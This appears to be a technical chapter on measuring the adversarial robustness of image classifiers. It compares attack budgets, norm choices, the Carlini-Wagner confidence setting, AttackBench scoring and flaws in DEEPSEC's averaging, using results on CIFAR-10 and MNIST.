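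The conversions between L2 and L∞ limits that hold for every model are too loose to be useful. On CIFAR-10, if no L2 change of up to 0.5 fools a model, the model is guaranteed to resist L∞ changes only up to 0.009. Robustness to L∞ changes of up to 8/255 guarantees robustness to L2 changes only up to 0.031.

An exact conversion does exist for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. As Risse and colleagues show, the distance from an image $x$ to the boundary of such a classifier, with weights $w$ and offset $b$, is

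$$d_{2} = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}}, \qquad d_{\infty} = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\sum_j |w_j|}.$$

The ratio between the L2 and L∞ distances depends on the weights, so it differs between classifiers. Suppose classifier A gives all 3,072 values equal weight and an image is at an L2 distance of 1.0 from its boundary. The L∞ distance is then 1.0/55.4, or 0.018. Classifier B uses only one value, and the same image is at a distance of 0.5 from its boundary in both norms. A is therefore more robust than B in L2 but less robust in L∞. For a neural network, the ratio can also vary between images.

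Risse and colleagues found a similar reversal between two real CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with MMR + AT for an L2 limit of 0.1 and the other with MMR-UNIV. The MMR + AT network was more robust at an L∞ limit of 2/255, but the MMR-UNIV network was more robust at an L2 limit of 0.1, even though the MMR + AT network had been trained for that limit. An average over attacks in different norms, such as the one DEEPSEC reports, therefore mixes quantities that have no common unit.

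Risse and colleagues measured how close images of different classes come to each other in each dataset. In L∞, the smallest distance is 0.88 on MNIST and 0.27 on CIFAR-10, which helps explain why MNIST can have a much larger limit. In L2, the smallest distance is lower on MNIST (3.03) than on CIFAR-10 (3.61). If ε is at least half the distance between two images of different classes, an attacker can turn both into the same image, and the classifier must get one of them wrong. Half the smallest L∞ distance is 0.44 on MNIST and 0.135 on CIFAR-10, and the customary limits are safely below these values.

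### Testing a defence outside its stated limit

The designers of a defence usually claim robustness in one norm and up to one limit. Dong and colleagues list the claimed norm and limit for each model. PGD-AT and TRADES are meant to resist L∞ changes of up to about 8/255, Convex is meant to resist L∞ changes of up to 2/255, and RSE and DeepDefense are meant to resist L2 changes. The team tested every model in both norms and over a range of limits. Under BIM at an L∞ limit of 8/255, DeepDefense had 0.0% accuracy.

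That result doesn't refute a claim about L2, and Convex's 34.3% at a limit of 8/255 doesn't refute a claim about 2/255. Dong and colleagues explain that they wanted a broad evaluation and didn't mean to contradict earlier results.

Testing a defence outside its designer's chosen norm is useful because a real attacker has no reason to stay within that norm. These tests can also show whether a defence works under other norms, which matters to someone choosing one for actual use. Dong and colleagues found that the adversarially trained models, which had trained only on L∞ changes, were also fairly robust in L2. The results are most useful when reported in a separate column from the test of the original claim.

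Some limits are too large for a useful test of any defence. Sharma and Chen attacked the feature-squeezing detector, which compares a network's output on an image with its output on simplified copies and flags large differences. Its designers had tested it against BIM at L∞ limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.008 on CIFAR-10. Sharma and Chen raised the limits until untargeted BIM succeeded on all 100 of their images, at 0.9 on MNIST and 0.07 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result suggests a weakness in the detector, since they report minimal visible distortion. They concede that the MNIST images are clearly distorted, and a limit of 0.5 is already enough to turn any image plain grey, so the MNIST result is not good evidence against the detector.

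### The Carlini-Wagner confidence setting

The Carlini-Wagner attacks have a setting called confidence, written κ, that makes the attacker go further than necessary. The setting appears in the attack's penalty for not yet having the wanted label:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, before conversion to a probability, and $t$ is the target class. The penalty stops falling once the target class's score equals the highest score among the other classes if κ is 0, or exceeds it by 40 if κ is 40.

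A larger lead helps an example get past a detector and transfer to other networks, but it requires a larger change to the image. Carlini and Wagner kept κ at 0 for their main attacks and raised it for transfer tests. Sharma and Chen measured the trade-off against the feature-squeezing detector, using untargeted L2 attacks on 100 random CIFAR-10 images.

| Confidence κ | Success against the detector | Average L2 change | Average L∞ change |
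|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0.033 |
| 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 0.073 |
| 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 0.130 |
| 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 0.243 |

The success rate triples between the first and third rows, while the average L2 change grows fivefold. At κ = 50, the average change is nearly three times the 0.5 limit that RobustBench uses. It is hard to tell from these figures how the detector would perform at a limit of 0.5, because the tester would need the L2 change for each image.

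Raising κ improves transfer only up to a point. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports tests in which adversarial MNIST examples made on an undefended network were tried on a distilled one, with 9,000 examples per setting. Success peaked at κ = 50. At higher values, it declined for randomly chosen targets and for the hardest targets, because the attack increasingly failed even on the undefended network.

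The same κ can also be large for one network and small for another. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of each image's raw scores and got an average of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one, so a κ of 40 is extreme on the first and small on the second. Readers can't compare attacks if a paper gives κ without the resulting distances.

The collaborative multi-task defence scored 96.2% under FGSM and 12.6% under Carlini-Wagner on MNIST, but the two attacks were allowed to change the image by different amounts. FGSM had an L∞ limit of 0.1, while Carlini-Wagner had κ = 40 and no limit. On Sharma and Chen's MNIST network, untargeted examples at κ = 40 had an average L∞ change of 0.83. If the multi-task examples needed similar changes, Carlini-Wagner changed some pixels about eight times as much as FGSM could, which partly explains the gap between the two scores.

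A high κ also makes every recorded minimum distance larger than necessary, so the converted robust accuracy is too high. For a direct attack on an ordinary classifier, κ should be 0.

### Comparing attacks over a range of limits

Plots of an attack's success rate against distance can also cross. *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compared BIM on CIFAR-10 with the momentum iterative attack, which carries over part of each step's direction into the next. The momentum attack did better at smaller L2 distances, but BIM overtook it where both were close to 100% success. Two papers that compared these attacks at different distances could therefore correctly report opposite winners.

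Wu and colleagues found that one set of attack parameters can be best at small distances and another at large ones, so testing with a single set may make an attack look weaker than it is at some distances. They argue that a real attacker could test the attack on a copy of the system and pick the best parameters for each distance.

In their procedure, the tester divides a stated range of distances, such as L2 changes from 0 to 3, into equal parts. The tester runs each attack with several sets of parameters and keeps the best result in each part. A smooth curve through these points, by default a fifth-order polynomial, represents the attack's best performance, and the area under the curve gives an overall ranking.

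Stating the range and trying several settings are good practice. But taking the best result in each part favours attacks with more settings to try, especially on a small sample, where some settings will look good by luck. Choosing the settings on one set of images and measuring success on another would avoid this.

The polynomial is harder to justify, because Wu and colleagues found that third-order and fourth-order fits could go below 0% or above 100%, and they acknowledge that choosing the order takes trial and error. They also offer straight lines between the points, which they recommend when there are five parts or fewer. Neither is necessary if the tester has the smallest successful distance for every image. Sorting those distances gives the exact measured curve, with one step per image, and publishing them lets readers compute the score at other limits.

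## Attacks given different amounts of computing

Two testers can run the same attack at the same limit ε and report different scores because one let it run for longer. For example, the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues lost about four points of accuracy when they gave PGD more steps and more starts. Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the length of the attack, and a short attack takes less computing and makes the defence look better.

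### What more steps, restarts and queries do

Extra restarts can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it, provided the tester counts an image as fooled if any restart succeeds. Extra steps usually lower it too, but this isn't guaranteed, because testers often change the step size along with the number of steps. When they do, the first 10 steps of a 100-step run differ from those of a 10-step run.

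How far accuracy falls depends on the defence. Dong and colleagues attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at the usual L∞ limit of 8/255, once with FGSM, which takes a single step, and once with 20 steps of BIM.

| Model | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| PGD-AT | 56.0% | 48.3% |
| ADP | 56.0% | 12.2% |
| Convex | 36.6% | 34.3% |
| JPEG compression | 31.2% | 3.2% |
| Undefended network | 21.6% | 0.0% |

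PGD-AT and ADP tie under FGSM, a one-step attack, but are 36 points apart under a 20-step attack. With 10,000 images the sampling error is about one point, so a larger test set could not have separated the two defences under FGSM.

Dong and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of steps or queries, up to 20,000 queries per image. They regard a defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 steps as more resistant than one whose accuracy falls to zero after ten. This difference matters if the attacker pays for each query or risks detection, but much less in a white-box test, where 100 steps take a fraction of a second.

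A defence whose accuracy curve stays high after thousands of queries may still be weak against another attack. The randomised defence RSE kept 79.7% accuracy under the query-only attack NES but only 23.5% under BIM. RSE's noise makes the model's answers vary from one query to the next, which makes the gradient that NES estimates from them unreliable.

### Logit squeezing, a defence that a short attack overstated

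In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks to give similar logits (raw class scores) to paired images. One version pairs each image with an adversarial copy, which takes a lot of computation. Another version, clean logit pairing, takes little computation because it uses only ordinary images. They reported that it resisted black-box PGD almost as well as adversarial training on two datasets. They also proposed logit squeezing, which penalises large logits and likewise takes little computation.

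Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own versions of the defences that need little computing, because the original team had not released trained models. They ran PGD on 1,000 random test images with the default settings and then with much more computing. The perturbation limit was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255, twice the customary value, on CIFAR-10.

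| Dataset and attack | Gradients per image | Logit squeezing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| MNIST, 200 steps, 1 start | 200 | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| MNIST, 200 steps, 10,000 starts | 2,000,000 | 5.0% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 steps, 1 start | 10 | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 400 steps, 1 start | 400 | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 400 steps, 100 starts | 40,000 | 1.7% | 6.7% |

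On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing leads adversarial training by 11 points under the ten-step attack but trails it by 5 points under the longest one. Both gaps are more than five standard errors wide, so the choice of 1,000 images doesn't explain them. The gradient counts for these attacks ignore early stopping.

When Mosbach and colleagues increased the number of steps in their attack on MNIST, they also raised the step size from 0.01 to about 0.2, so the fall from 70.6% to 39.0% reflects both changes. The further fall to 5.0% comes from restarts alone.

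Restarts matter so much here because logit squeezing fills the loss surface with small peaks. PGD climbs the peak nearest its starting point and gets stuck there, even if a higher one elsewhere would fool the model. Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD from 10,000 starts on single images, against the related clean-pairing network, and plotted the final losses. A loss above −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, means the model gives the true class a probability below 10%, so one of the other nine classes must have a higher probability. On some images only a rare starting point led to a loss that high. If one start in 1,000 works, 100 starts succeed 9.5% of the time, and 10,000 starts almost always succeed.

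More computing did not make up for a weaker attack. The team also ran the query-only attack SPSA for 200 steps with batches of 8,192, or about 1.6 million forward passes per image. SPSA lowered the accuracy of logit squeezing on MNIST only to 54.1%, while PGD lowered it to 39.0% with 200 gradients.

*Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) later tested this family of defences with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, restarted five times. It also found that they were not robust enough against strong attacks unless combined with adversarial training, but argues that they still help against weaker attackers.

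The more computationally demanding pairing method held up better. Without any other adversarial training, it kept 88.9% accuracy on MNIST and 10.7% on CIFAR-10 under the longest attacks, slightly more than adversarial training did. Mosbach and colleagues did not settle whether this was real robustness or another distorted loss surface. The original team had released one such model for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, and longer attacks cut its accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6%.

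One recommendation is to try many combinations of step size and step count, then restart the attack many times with the best combination. Trying many settings is fair to the defence because every success is a real adversarial example within the perturbation limit.

### Why equal step counts are not equal budgets

Papers often compare attacks at the same number of steps, but restarts, internal searches and averaging over random draws all multiply the number of gradients an attack computes. Running PGD for 100 steps from each of five starts takes as many gradients as running it for 500 steps from one.

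The amount of computing an attack uses depends on its code as well as its algorithm. Carlini-Wagner and the minimum-distance attack FAB both compare the scores of two classes at each step. An efficient program subtracts one score from the other and computes a single gradient of the difference. Some published versions compute a gradient for each score and then subtract, which gives the same result but takes twice as many backward passes.

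### AttackBench's common limit

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares attacks under the same limit on computation. It wraps each model in code that counts the forward and backward passes for every image. The limit is 2,000 passes in total, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps.

When an image reaches the limit, the wrapper starts returning the correct label and a gradient of zero. The attack's code keeps running but can make no further progress on that image. Other images in the same batch continue until they reach their own limits. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful change, because some attack programs return their last image even when an earlier one was better.

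This design lets Cinà and colleagues test an attack without editing its code. They kept every program's default settings, except for most versions of Carlini-Wagner, which they shortened so that the whole search fit within 2,000 passes.

They used the entire CIFAR-10 test set and five models:

- C1 is an ordinary undefended network.
- C2 has a certified defence.
- C3 uses adversarial training that aims to generalise to attacks not seen in training.
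- C4 hides its gradient by keeping only the largest activations in each layer.
- C5 uses adversarial training with additional generated images.

The benchmark covers 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' original code. Of these, 6 are for L0, 21 for L1, 42 for L2 and 33 for L∞. Each ran untargeted on all five models, for a total of 510 CIFAR-10 experiments. A smaller set of attacks also ran on 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

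For fixed-limit attacks, the benchmark searches for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds, much as Dong and colleagues did. For L∞, the search starts at ε = 1/255, doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success. Once it has found one ε that fails and one that succeeds, it switches to binary search. The ten trials share the 2,000 passes, so each gets 200, enough for about 100 gradient steps.

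### The optimality score

For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest change that any attack in the benchmark found. These distances give a robustness curve for an imaginary "best attack", which combines the best result on every image. An attack's optimality score measures how close its own curve comes to this one:

$$\xi_i = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_i}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}, \qquad A_i = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_i(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

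- $\rho_i(\varepsilon)$ is the model's robust accuracy under attack $i$ at limit ε.
- $A_i$ is the area under that curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack.
- $A^*$ is the same area for the combined best attack.
- $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest limit at which the combined attack fools the model on every image.
- $\rho$ is the model's accuracy with no attack, so $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ is the area that a completely useless attack would leave.

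(The published formula prints $\rho(\varepsilon_0)$, which would be zero for the best attack, but the accompanying explanation makes clear that clean accuracy is meant.)

An attack scores 100% if it matches the best result on every image and 0% if it never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$. Its overall score is the average over the models.

The five invented images from the discussion of robustness curves show how it works. Their smallest known distances are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5, so clean accuracy is 80% and $\varepsilon_0$ is 1.5. The area under a robustness curve equals the average distance, with any distance above $\varepsilon_0$ counted as $\varepsilon_0$. For the best attack this is 0.56. Suppose another attack finds 0.6 on the third image instead of 0.4, fails completely on the fifth, and matches the best attack elsewhere. Its area is 0.60, and its score is

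$$\frac{0.8 \times 1.5 - 0.60}{0.8 \times 1.5 - 0.56} = 94\%.$$

Failing on the fifth image doesn't lower the attack's score, because that image sets $\varepsilon_0$. If its smallest distance were 3 instead of 1.5, the same attack would score 97% with the same two shortcomings. A single very resistant image can therefore raise all the scores and bring them closer together, so the gaps between attacks are harder to interpret than their order.

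### Which attacks led

| Norm | Highest score on CIFAR-10 | Next highest |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | AutoPGD for L1, 90.9% |
| L2 | DDN, 92.9% | AutoPGD, 92.9% |
| L∞ | Targeted AutoPGD, 97.6% | AutoPGD, 97.5% |

The σ-zero, FMN, PDPGD and DDN attacks are all minimum-distance attacks. Targeted AutoPGD aims at several wrong labels in turn and keeps the best result, so it serves as an untargeted attack. Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient, so that its size doesn't determine the length of the step, and that none of the first-placed attacks uses a fixed step size. (Cinà is one of the designers of σ-zero, and Rony is one of the designers of DDN. The code is public, so others can check the ranking.)

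DDN and AutoPGD tie on average in L2, but they do well on different models. DDN scores 88.7% on the certified model C2, compared with 81.1% for AutoPGD. On C4, whose gradient is masked, AutoPGD scores 92.8% and DDN 83.2%. It is therefore better to test a new defence with both attacks than to choose the one with the higher average.

A single model can greatly change an attack's average score. The L2 version of FAB from the AdvLib library scores between 86% and 97% on four of the models but 1.2% on C4, so it averages about 75%. Without C4 it would average 94%, close to DDN's average.

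### Faults in the attack code

The same attack can score very differently depending on whose code the tester runs. AutoPGD for L1 scored 90.9% in its original version and 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the number of starts, since the original uses one and ART uses five. The extra starts used so many passes at the first few limits that too few were left for smaller limits.

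In L2, ART's BIM scored 22.6%, while a single-step attack scored 37.9% with only 61 passes. Foolbox's version of BIM averaged about 88% on the same five models. A researcher who compared a new attack with ART's BIM would see a large improvement, but it would be little evidence of the new attack's strength.

A different loss function had a similar effect on ImageNet. The original AutoPGD scored 36.2% in L2 and 39.1% in L∞, while the AdvLib version scored 95.9% and 97%. The original used cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and AdvLib's default loss is based on the gap between class scores.

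Some attack programs crashed. The original code for the Brendel-Bethge attack, which moves along the boundary between classes, stops if any of its starting images fails to fool the model. DeepFool in TorchAttacks fails on a whole batch when a label equals the number of classes, and Foolbox's FMN for L0 can read past the end of an array. Testers can notice a crash more easily than a poor default setting, which produces a believable score.

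One set of published results also looks wrong. TorchAttacks' AutoPGD made one forward pass and no backward passes on C1 in L2, and its success rate was 5.2%, about the share of images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassifies with no attack. The formula should give it a score close to zero, but the listed score is 66.2%. The other models have similar entries. Either the recorded counts or the scores are wrong, so the lower part of the ranking is less trustworthy than the top, where success rates are close to 100%.

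### What the AttackBench scores leave open

The best attack in the formula is only the best that this collection of programs found, so an adversarial example that all of them miss doesn't affect the scores. A new attack that finds smaller changes lowers the scores of the old ones, even though they work as well as before, so AttackBench recalculates the ranking whenever someone adds an attack.

The combined attack also had far more computing than any single attack. In L2, it takes the best result from 42 runs, which together could use up to 84,000 passes per image. Cinà and colleagues observe that no attack reaches 100% and suggest that testers combine attacks. Combining attacks probably helps, but part of the gap may come from the extra computing. Separating the two effects would require giving a single attack all 84,000 passes.

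A budget of 2,000 passes also suits some attacks better than others. A minimum-distance attack can use all of it for one continuous search, while a fixed-limit attack has to divide it among ten values of ε. AutoPGD still came first in L∞, so it may be stronger than its score suggests when a tester needs only one value of ε. ART's five restarts were a bad choice at 2,000 passes but could be a good one at 20,000. Scores at several budgets would show which attacks do well with few passes and which keep improving with more.

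The amount of computing in 2,000 passes also varies. On C1 in L2, FAB made 361 forward and 1,620 backward passes. If a backward pass takes as much computing as two forward passes, that is about 20% more computing than 1,000 of each. Running times can differ much more. On C5, the original targeted AutoPGD scored 97.5% and AdvLib's version 96.8%, but the original took 3.5 times as long.

The limit is reasonable for ranking attacks but too low for establishing that a doubtful defence is robust. The attack that reduced logit squeezing's accuracy to 5.0% could compute 2,000 times as many gradients per image as this limit allows.

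### Counting queries or measuring time

When attackers have no access to the model's weights, researchers usually measure an attack's effort by the number of queries. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) survey 164 query-only and transfer attacks in *SoK* and argue that this count leaves out the work attackers do on their own computers.

BayesOpt and RayS are attacks that use only the predicted label. BayesOpt builds a statistical model of earlier answers to choose each query, while RayS chooses its queries with very little calculation. With few queries, BayesOpt succeeded more often, but in the same running time RayS succeeded much more often. An attacker who pays for every query would prefer BayesOpt, while one with cheap queries and a slow computer would prefer RayS. When the attacker could also see the model's probabilities, the simpler Square Attack beat BayesOpt on both measures.

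Comparing attacks by query count can also be unfair if one has resources the other lacks. An earlier paper had reported that ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack, but ODS-RGF could use four substitute models and Square Attack had none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four models. They first tried adversarial examples made on those models, then ran Square Attack only on the images for which these examples failed. The average fell to 117 queries.

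For transfer attacks, they recommend comparing results at equal running time instead of equal steps. After 100 steps, SMI-FGSM looked slightly better than MIDI-FGSM. But MIDI-FGSM takes about half as long per step, and it was ahead when each attack ran for 30 minutes per batch.

Running time depends on the machine and the code, so the number of passes through the network is a better measure for comparing algorithms. Running time is better for judging what an attacker with a given computer can do. A paper can easily report both.

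More steps can also make a transfer attack worse. Against one adversarially trained network, success peaked at around ten steps, although the loss on the substitute models kept rising for much longer. The extra steps fitted the images more closely to the substitutes but not to the target. Suya and colleagues used only 100 ImageNet photographs for these tests, so small gaps between their curves could be due to chance, but their general point about computing doesn't depend on the dataset.

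### More images or a stronger attack

A tester with a fixed amount of computing has to choose between attacking more images and attacking each one for longer. A million gradient steps pay for 100 steps on each of 10,000 images or 1,000 steps on each of 1,000 images. With $n$ images and $G$ steps per image, the measured score is

$$\hat p = p + b(G) + e_n, \qquad n \times G = 1{,}000{,}000.$$

Here $p$ is the true robust accuracy. The bias $b(G)$ is the share of images that have an adversarial example within ε which $G$ steps fail to find. It can't be negative, and it doesn't shrink when the tester adds images. The sampling error $e_n$ can be positive or negative. Combining the bias with the standard error gives the typical total error:

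$$\sqrt{b(G)^2 + SE^2}.$$

The figures below are invented to illustrate the trade-off. The true robust accuracy is 50%, and the bias falls smoothly from 3 percentage points at 100 steps to 0.5 at 1,000 steps.

| Images | Steps per image | Average reading | 95% margin | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 53.0% | ±1.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 5,000 | 200 | 51.7% | ±1.4 | 1.9 |
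| 2,000 | 500 | 50.9% | ±2.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50.5% | ±3.1 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 50.3% | ±4.4 | 2.3 |

The score from 10,000 images has the narrowest interval, 52% to 54%, but the largest error, and its interval excludes the true value. The interval from 1,000 images, 47.4% to 53.6%, includes it. The best sample size in this example is around 2,000 images.

Readers can calculate the sampling margin from the number of images, but they can't calculate the bias from a typical results table. This is a good reason to prefer the stronger attack when in doubt. Readers can at least see that a result with a wide margin is uncertain, whereas the 53% looks precise even though it is wrong.

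The larger sample is better when the short attack finds nearly everything a longer one would. In the example, 10,000 images at 100 steps would be better than 1,000 images at 1,000 steps if the short attack's bias were below about 1.6 points instead of 3. Detecting a difference of about one point between two defences also requires a large sample.

In Mosbach and colleagues' results for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, going from one start to 100 lowered the score by 0.9 points, less than the ±1.5-point margin from using 1,000 images. Testing more images would have been a better use of that computing. For logit squeezing on MNIST, extra starts lowered the score by 34 points, far more than the ±3.0-point margin before they were added.

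Attacking both defences on the same images reduces the sampling error in a comparison, but it doesn't cancel the bias from a weak attack, because that bias can differ between defences. On CIFAR-10, the ten-step attack overstated accuracy under attack by at least 25 percentage points for logit squeezing and at least 9 for adversarial training.

A small trial can show which case applies. The tester runs both the 100-step and the 1,000-step attack on the same 200 random images. If the longer attack succeeds on six images where the shorter one failed, the bias at 100 steps is at least about 3 percentage points, with a margin of ±2.4 points. The trial needs at most 220,000 gradient computations. It can't reveal a fault that both attacks share, such as the inaccurate gradients that inflated DiffPure's score.

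The tester can also combine the two designs, since an image that a short attack has already fooled doesn't need a longer one. Suppose 50 steps on all 10,000 images leave 54% correctly classified. This takes at most 500,000 gradients, and the other 500,000 pay for 1,000 steps on each of 500 survivors chosen at random. If 468 of those 500 survive again, the estimate is

$$0.54 \times \frac{468}{500} = 50.5\%.$$

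The margin is ±1.5 points, about half the margin from spending the same million gradients on 1,000 images at 1,000 steps each.

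## How counting rules and averages change the reported robustness

The two-stage test gives a longer attack to images that survived a short one. *DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019) did nearly the reverse. It scored the defences against each attack using only the images on which that attack had fooled an undefended network. As a result, a weak attack appeared more effective than its stronger version. *DEEPSEC* also averaged each defence's scores over all the attacks, and that average depends heavily on which attacks are included.

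### How DEEPSEC scored the defences

DEEPSEC, the platform that produced some of the running times quoted earlier, combines 16 attacks and 13 defences. Three of the defences are detectors, which flag suspicious images, and the other ten are meant to label every image correctly.

For each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, Ling and colleagues trained an undefended network and randomly chose 1,000 images that it classified correctly. They ran every attack on this network, starting from those images, and stored the results. They then tested each defended network only on the stored images that had fooled the undefended one.

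All the defences therefore face the same images under any one attack, but the sets differ between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the LLC attack fooled the undefended network on 134 of the 1,000 seeds, so its set contains 134 images. The set for ILLC, the iterative version of LLC, contains 1,000 because that attack succeeded on every seed. Ling and colleagues dropped the failures, whereas Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who had the same problem in their filter tests, replaced each failure to keep the sets equal.

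DEEPSEC's accuracy figures are therefore recovery rates, like those in the filter tests: the share of successful examples that a defence labels correctly.

### How a weak attack came out ahead

LLC is FGSM aimed at the least likely class, and ILLC is BIM aimed at the same class. LLC appears to be the better attack if we look only at the defended CIFAR-10 networks. Their average accuracy is 39.4% under LLC and 58.7% under ILLC, and accuracy is lower under LLC on every network but one, often by more than 20 points.

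In *Comparing attack effectiveness is done incorrectly*, a comment on the project's code page, Carlini (2019) traced this reversal to the discarded images. The network trained adversarially with PGD, the method of Mądry and colleagues, shows how the reversal arises.

| | LLC | ILLC |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds attacked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Examples that fooled the undefended network | 134 | 1,000 |
| Examples that also fooled the defended network | 52 | 163 |
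| Share of the replayed examples | 38.8% | 16.3% |
| Share of the 1,000 seeds | at least 5.2% | 16.3% |

LLC fooled the defended network on 52 images and ILLC fooled it on 163. LLC's percentage is higher only because its denominator is much smaller.

Error bars would not have revealed the problem. By the usual formula, the margins are ±8.3 points for LLC and ±2.3 for ILLC, so the two intervals are far from overlapping. The rates are about five standard errors apart, and a reader who ran a significance test would become more confident in the wrong conclusion. The margin for LLC measures how well the 134 images represent other images on which LLC fools the undefended network. It doesn't account for the images on which LLC failed.

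Those 134 images are probably also easier to attack than average, since a single step was enough to push each of them into its least likely class. A fairer comparison would count how often ILLC's examples fool the defended network on the same 134 images.

### What the other 866 images could change

The figure of 5.2% is a lower bound, because nobody tried LLC's other 866 images on the defended network. Let $s$ be the share of seeds on which an attack fools the undefended network and $r$ the share of those examples that also fool the defended one. If $u$ is the share of the discarded images that would have fooled the defended network, the success rate over all the seeds is

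$$s\,r + (1-s)\,u.$$

DEEPSEC reports $1-r$ and leaves $u$ unknown. For LLC, the formula gives

$$0.134 \times 0.388 + 0.866\,u = 5.2\% + 0.866\,u,$$

which could be anything from 5.2% to 91.8%. LLC would draw level with ILLC if it fooled the defended network on 111 of the 866 images, or 12.8% of them.

That is plausible. Ling and colleagues chose seeds that the undefended network classified correctly, and the defended network may get some of them wrong even without an attack. The scoring rule also seems to change between the two networks. A targeted attack normally succeeds only if it produces the chosen label. If Ling and colleagues applied that rule to the undefended network, some of the 866 images may already have fooled it into a different wrong label. But on the defended network, any wrong label lowers the accuracy. Carlini noted in an early draft of his critique that DEEPSEC scores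 targeted attacks by accuracy in this way.

The published figures can't establish which attack does more damage when replayed. Carlini, citing earlier research, calls ILLC much stronger than the other attack, and the results on the undefended network support him. But an attack that is stronger on the network it was fitted to can be weaker on another. Suya and colleagues found this when they ran transfer attacks for too many steps.

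Ling and colleagues could have settled the question with little computation. Running the 866 images through a defended network takes one forward pass per image. Even if they had deleted the files, they could have regenerated the images with LLC, which takes only one gradient per image.

The DEEPSEC team replied to Carlini that 100% minus the accuracy in this table is not an attack success rate. They explained that the table measures how well defences handle successful adversarial examples, and that a separate table compares the attacks on the undefended network, where LLC is clearly weaker. Carlini agreed with this reading, but he worried that people would cite the paper as evidence that LLC beats ILLC against defended models, because no other table in the paper compares the two attacks against those models.

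The reply does justify comparing two defences under the same attack, because both face the same images. But that comparison can still mislead if one defence damages images that didn't need repairing. Here is an invented case with LLC's set sizes:

| | Correct on the 134 successful examples | Correct on the other 866 | Correct on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 80% | 70% | 71.3% |
| Defence B | 60% | 95% | 90.3% |

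A beats B by 20 points under DEEPSEC's rule, but B beats A by 19 when all the attacked images are counted. Such a reversal can be larger when the attack fails more often on the undefended network.

### Averages over a mixed list of attacks

One of DEEPSEC's ten non-detecting defences is region-based classification, which classifies many random points close to the input and returns the most common label. The results table has 19 attack rows because some of the 16 attacks appear with more than one setting. The defence's accuracy averages 26.1% over all 19 rows, about 68% over the L2 attacks alone, and about 0.1% over the L∞ attacks alone.

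The likely explanation is that the attacks' examples lie at different distances from the class boundary. A minimum-distance L2 attack usually stops just past the boundary, so many of the random points near its example fall on the correct side and outvote the others. The L∞ attacks change the image by as much as a large fixed limit allows, which leaves it deep inside the wrong class.

The 26.1% accuracy depends on how many attacks of each kind Ling and colleagues happened to include, and it does not describe the defence's performance against either kind. With the defence and individual attacks unchanged, the average would be 34% if the list had equal numbers of L2 and L∞ attacks, and 51% if it had three L2 attacks for every L∞ attack.

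Carlini points out that such an average describes an attacker who picks a norm at random, then picks a random attack that uses that norm, and sticks with it however badly it works. No attacker would behave like this. In Carlini (2019), *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis*, he argues that looking at the worst case is the main thing that separates security from other kinds of robustness.

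Which defence looked best also depended on the average. Ling and colleagues highlighted naive adversarial training, which trains on single-step adversarial examples, because it had the highest average on CIFAR-10. According to Carlini, it had been less accurate than PGD adversarial training in every norm under earlier direct attacks.

Faulty PGD training may have contributed to that result along with the averaging. Carlini lists three departures from the original method. Ling and colleagues mixed clean images into the training, while the original uses only adversarial ones. They used a smaller network, although Mądry and colleagues had stressed that the method needs a large one. They also stopped after 20 passes through the training data instead of 83. If the table had included a properly trained network, naive adversarial training might have scored worse than PGD training even on the average.

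Adding weak attacks also raises the average accuracy. Suppose a defence keeps 90% accuracy under one attack and 40% under each of three others, for an average of 52.5%. If the tester adds six more attacks that each leave 90%, the average rises to 75%. The same defence now appears 22.5 points more robust, and the longer list of attacks makes the test look more thorough.

### Pooled, averaged and worst-case scores

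Sample sizes add another complication, because a tester can combine attacks by counting images or by counting attacks. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the model still classifies image $i$ correctly under attack $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. If attack $j$ ran on $n_j$ images, its own score is $p_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_i c_{ij}$. With $m$ attacks, the usual summaries are

$$\text{pooled} = \frac{\sum_j n_j\,p_j}{\sum_j n_j}, \qquad \text{average} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j p_j, \qquad \text{lowest score} = \min_j\, p_j.$$

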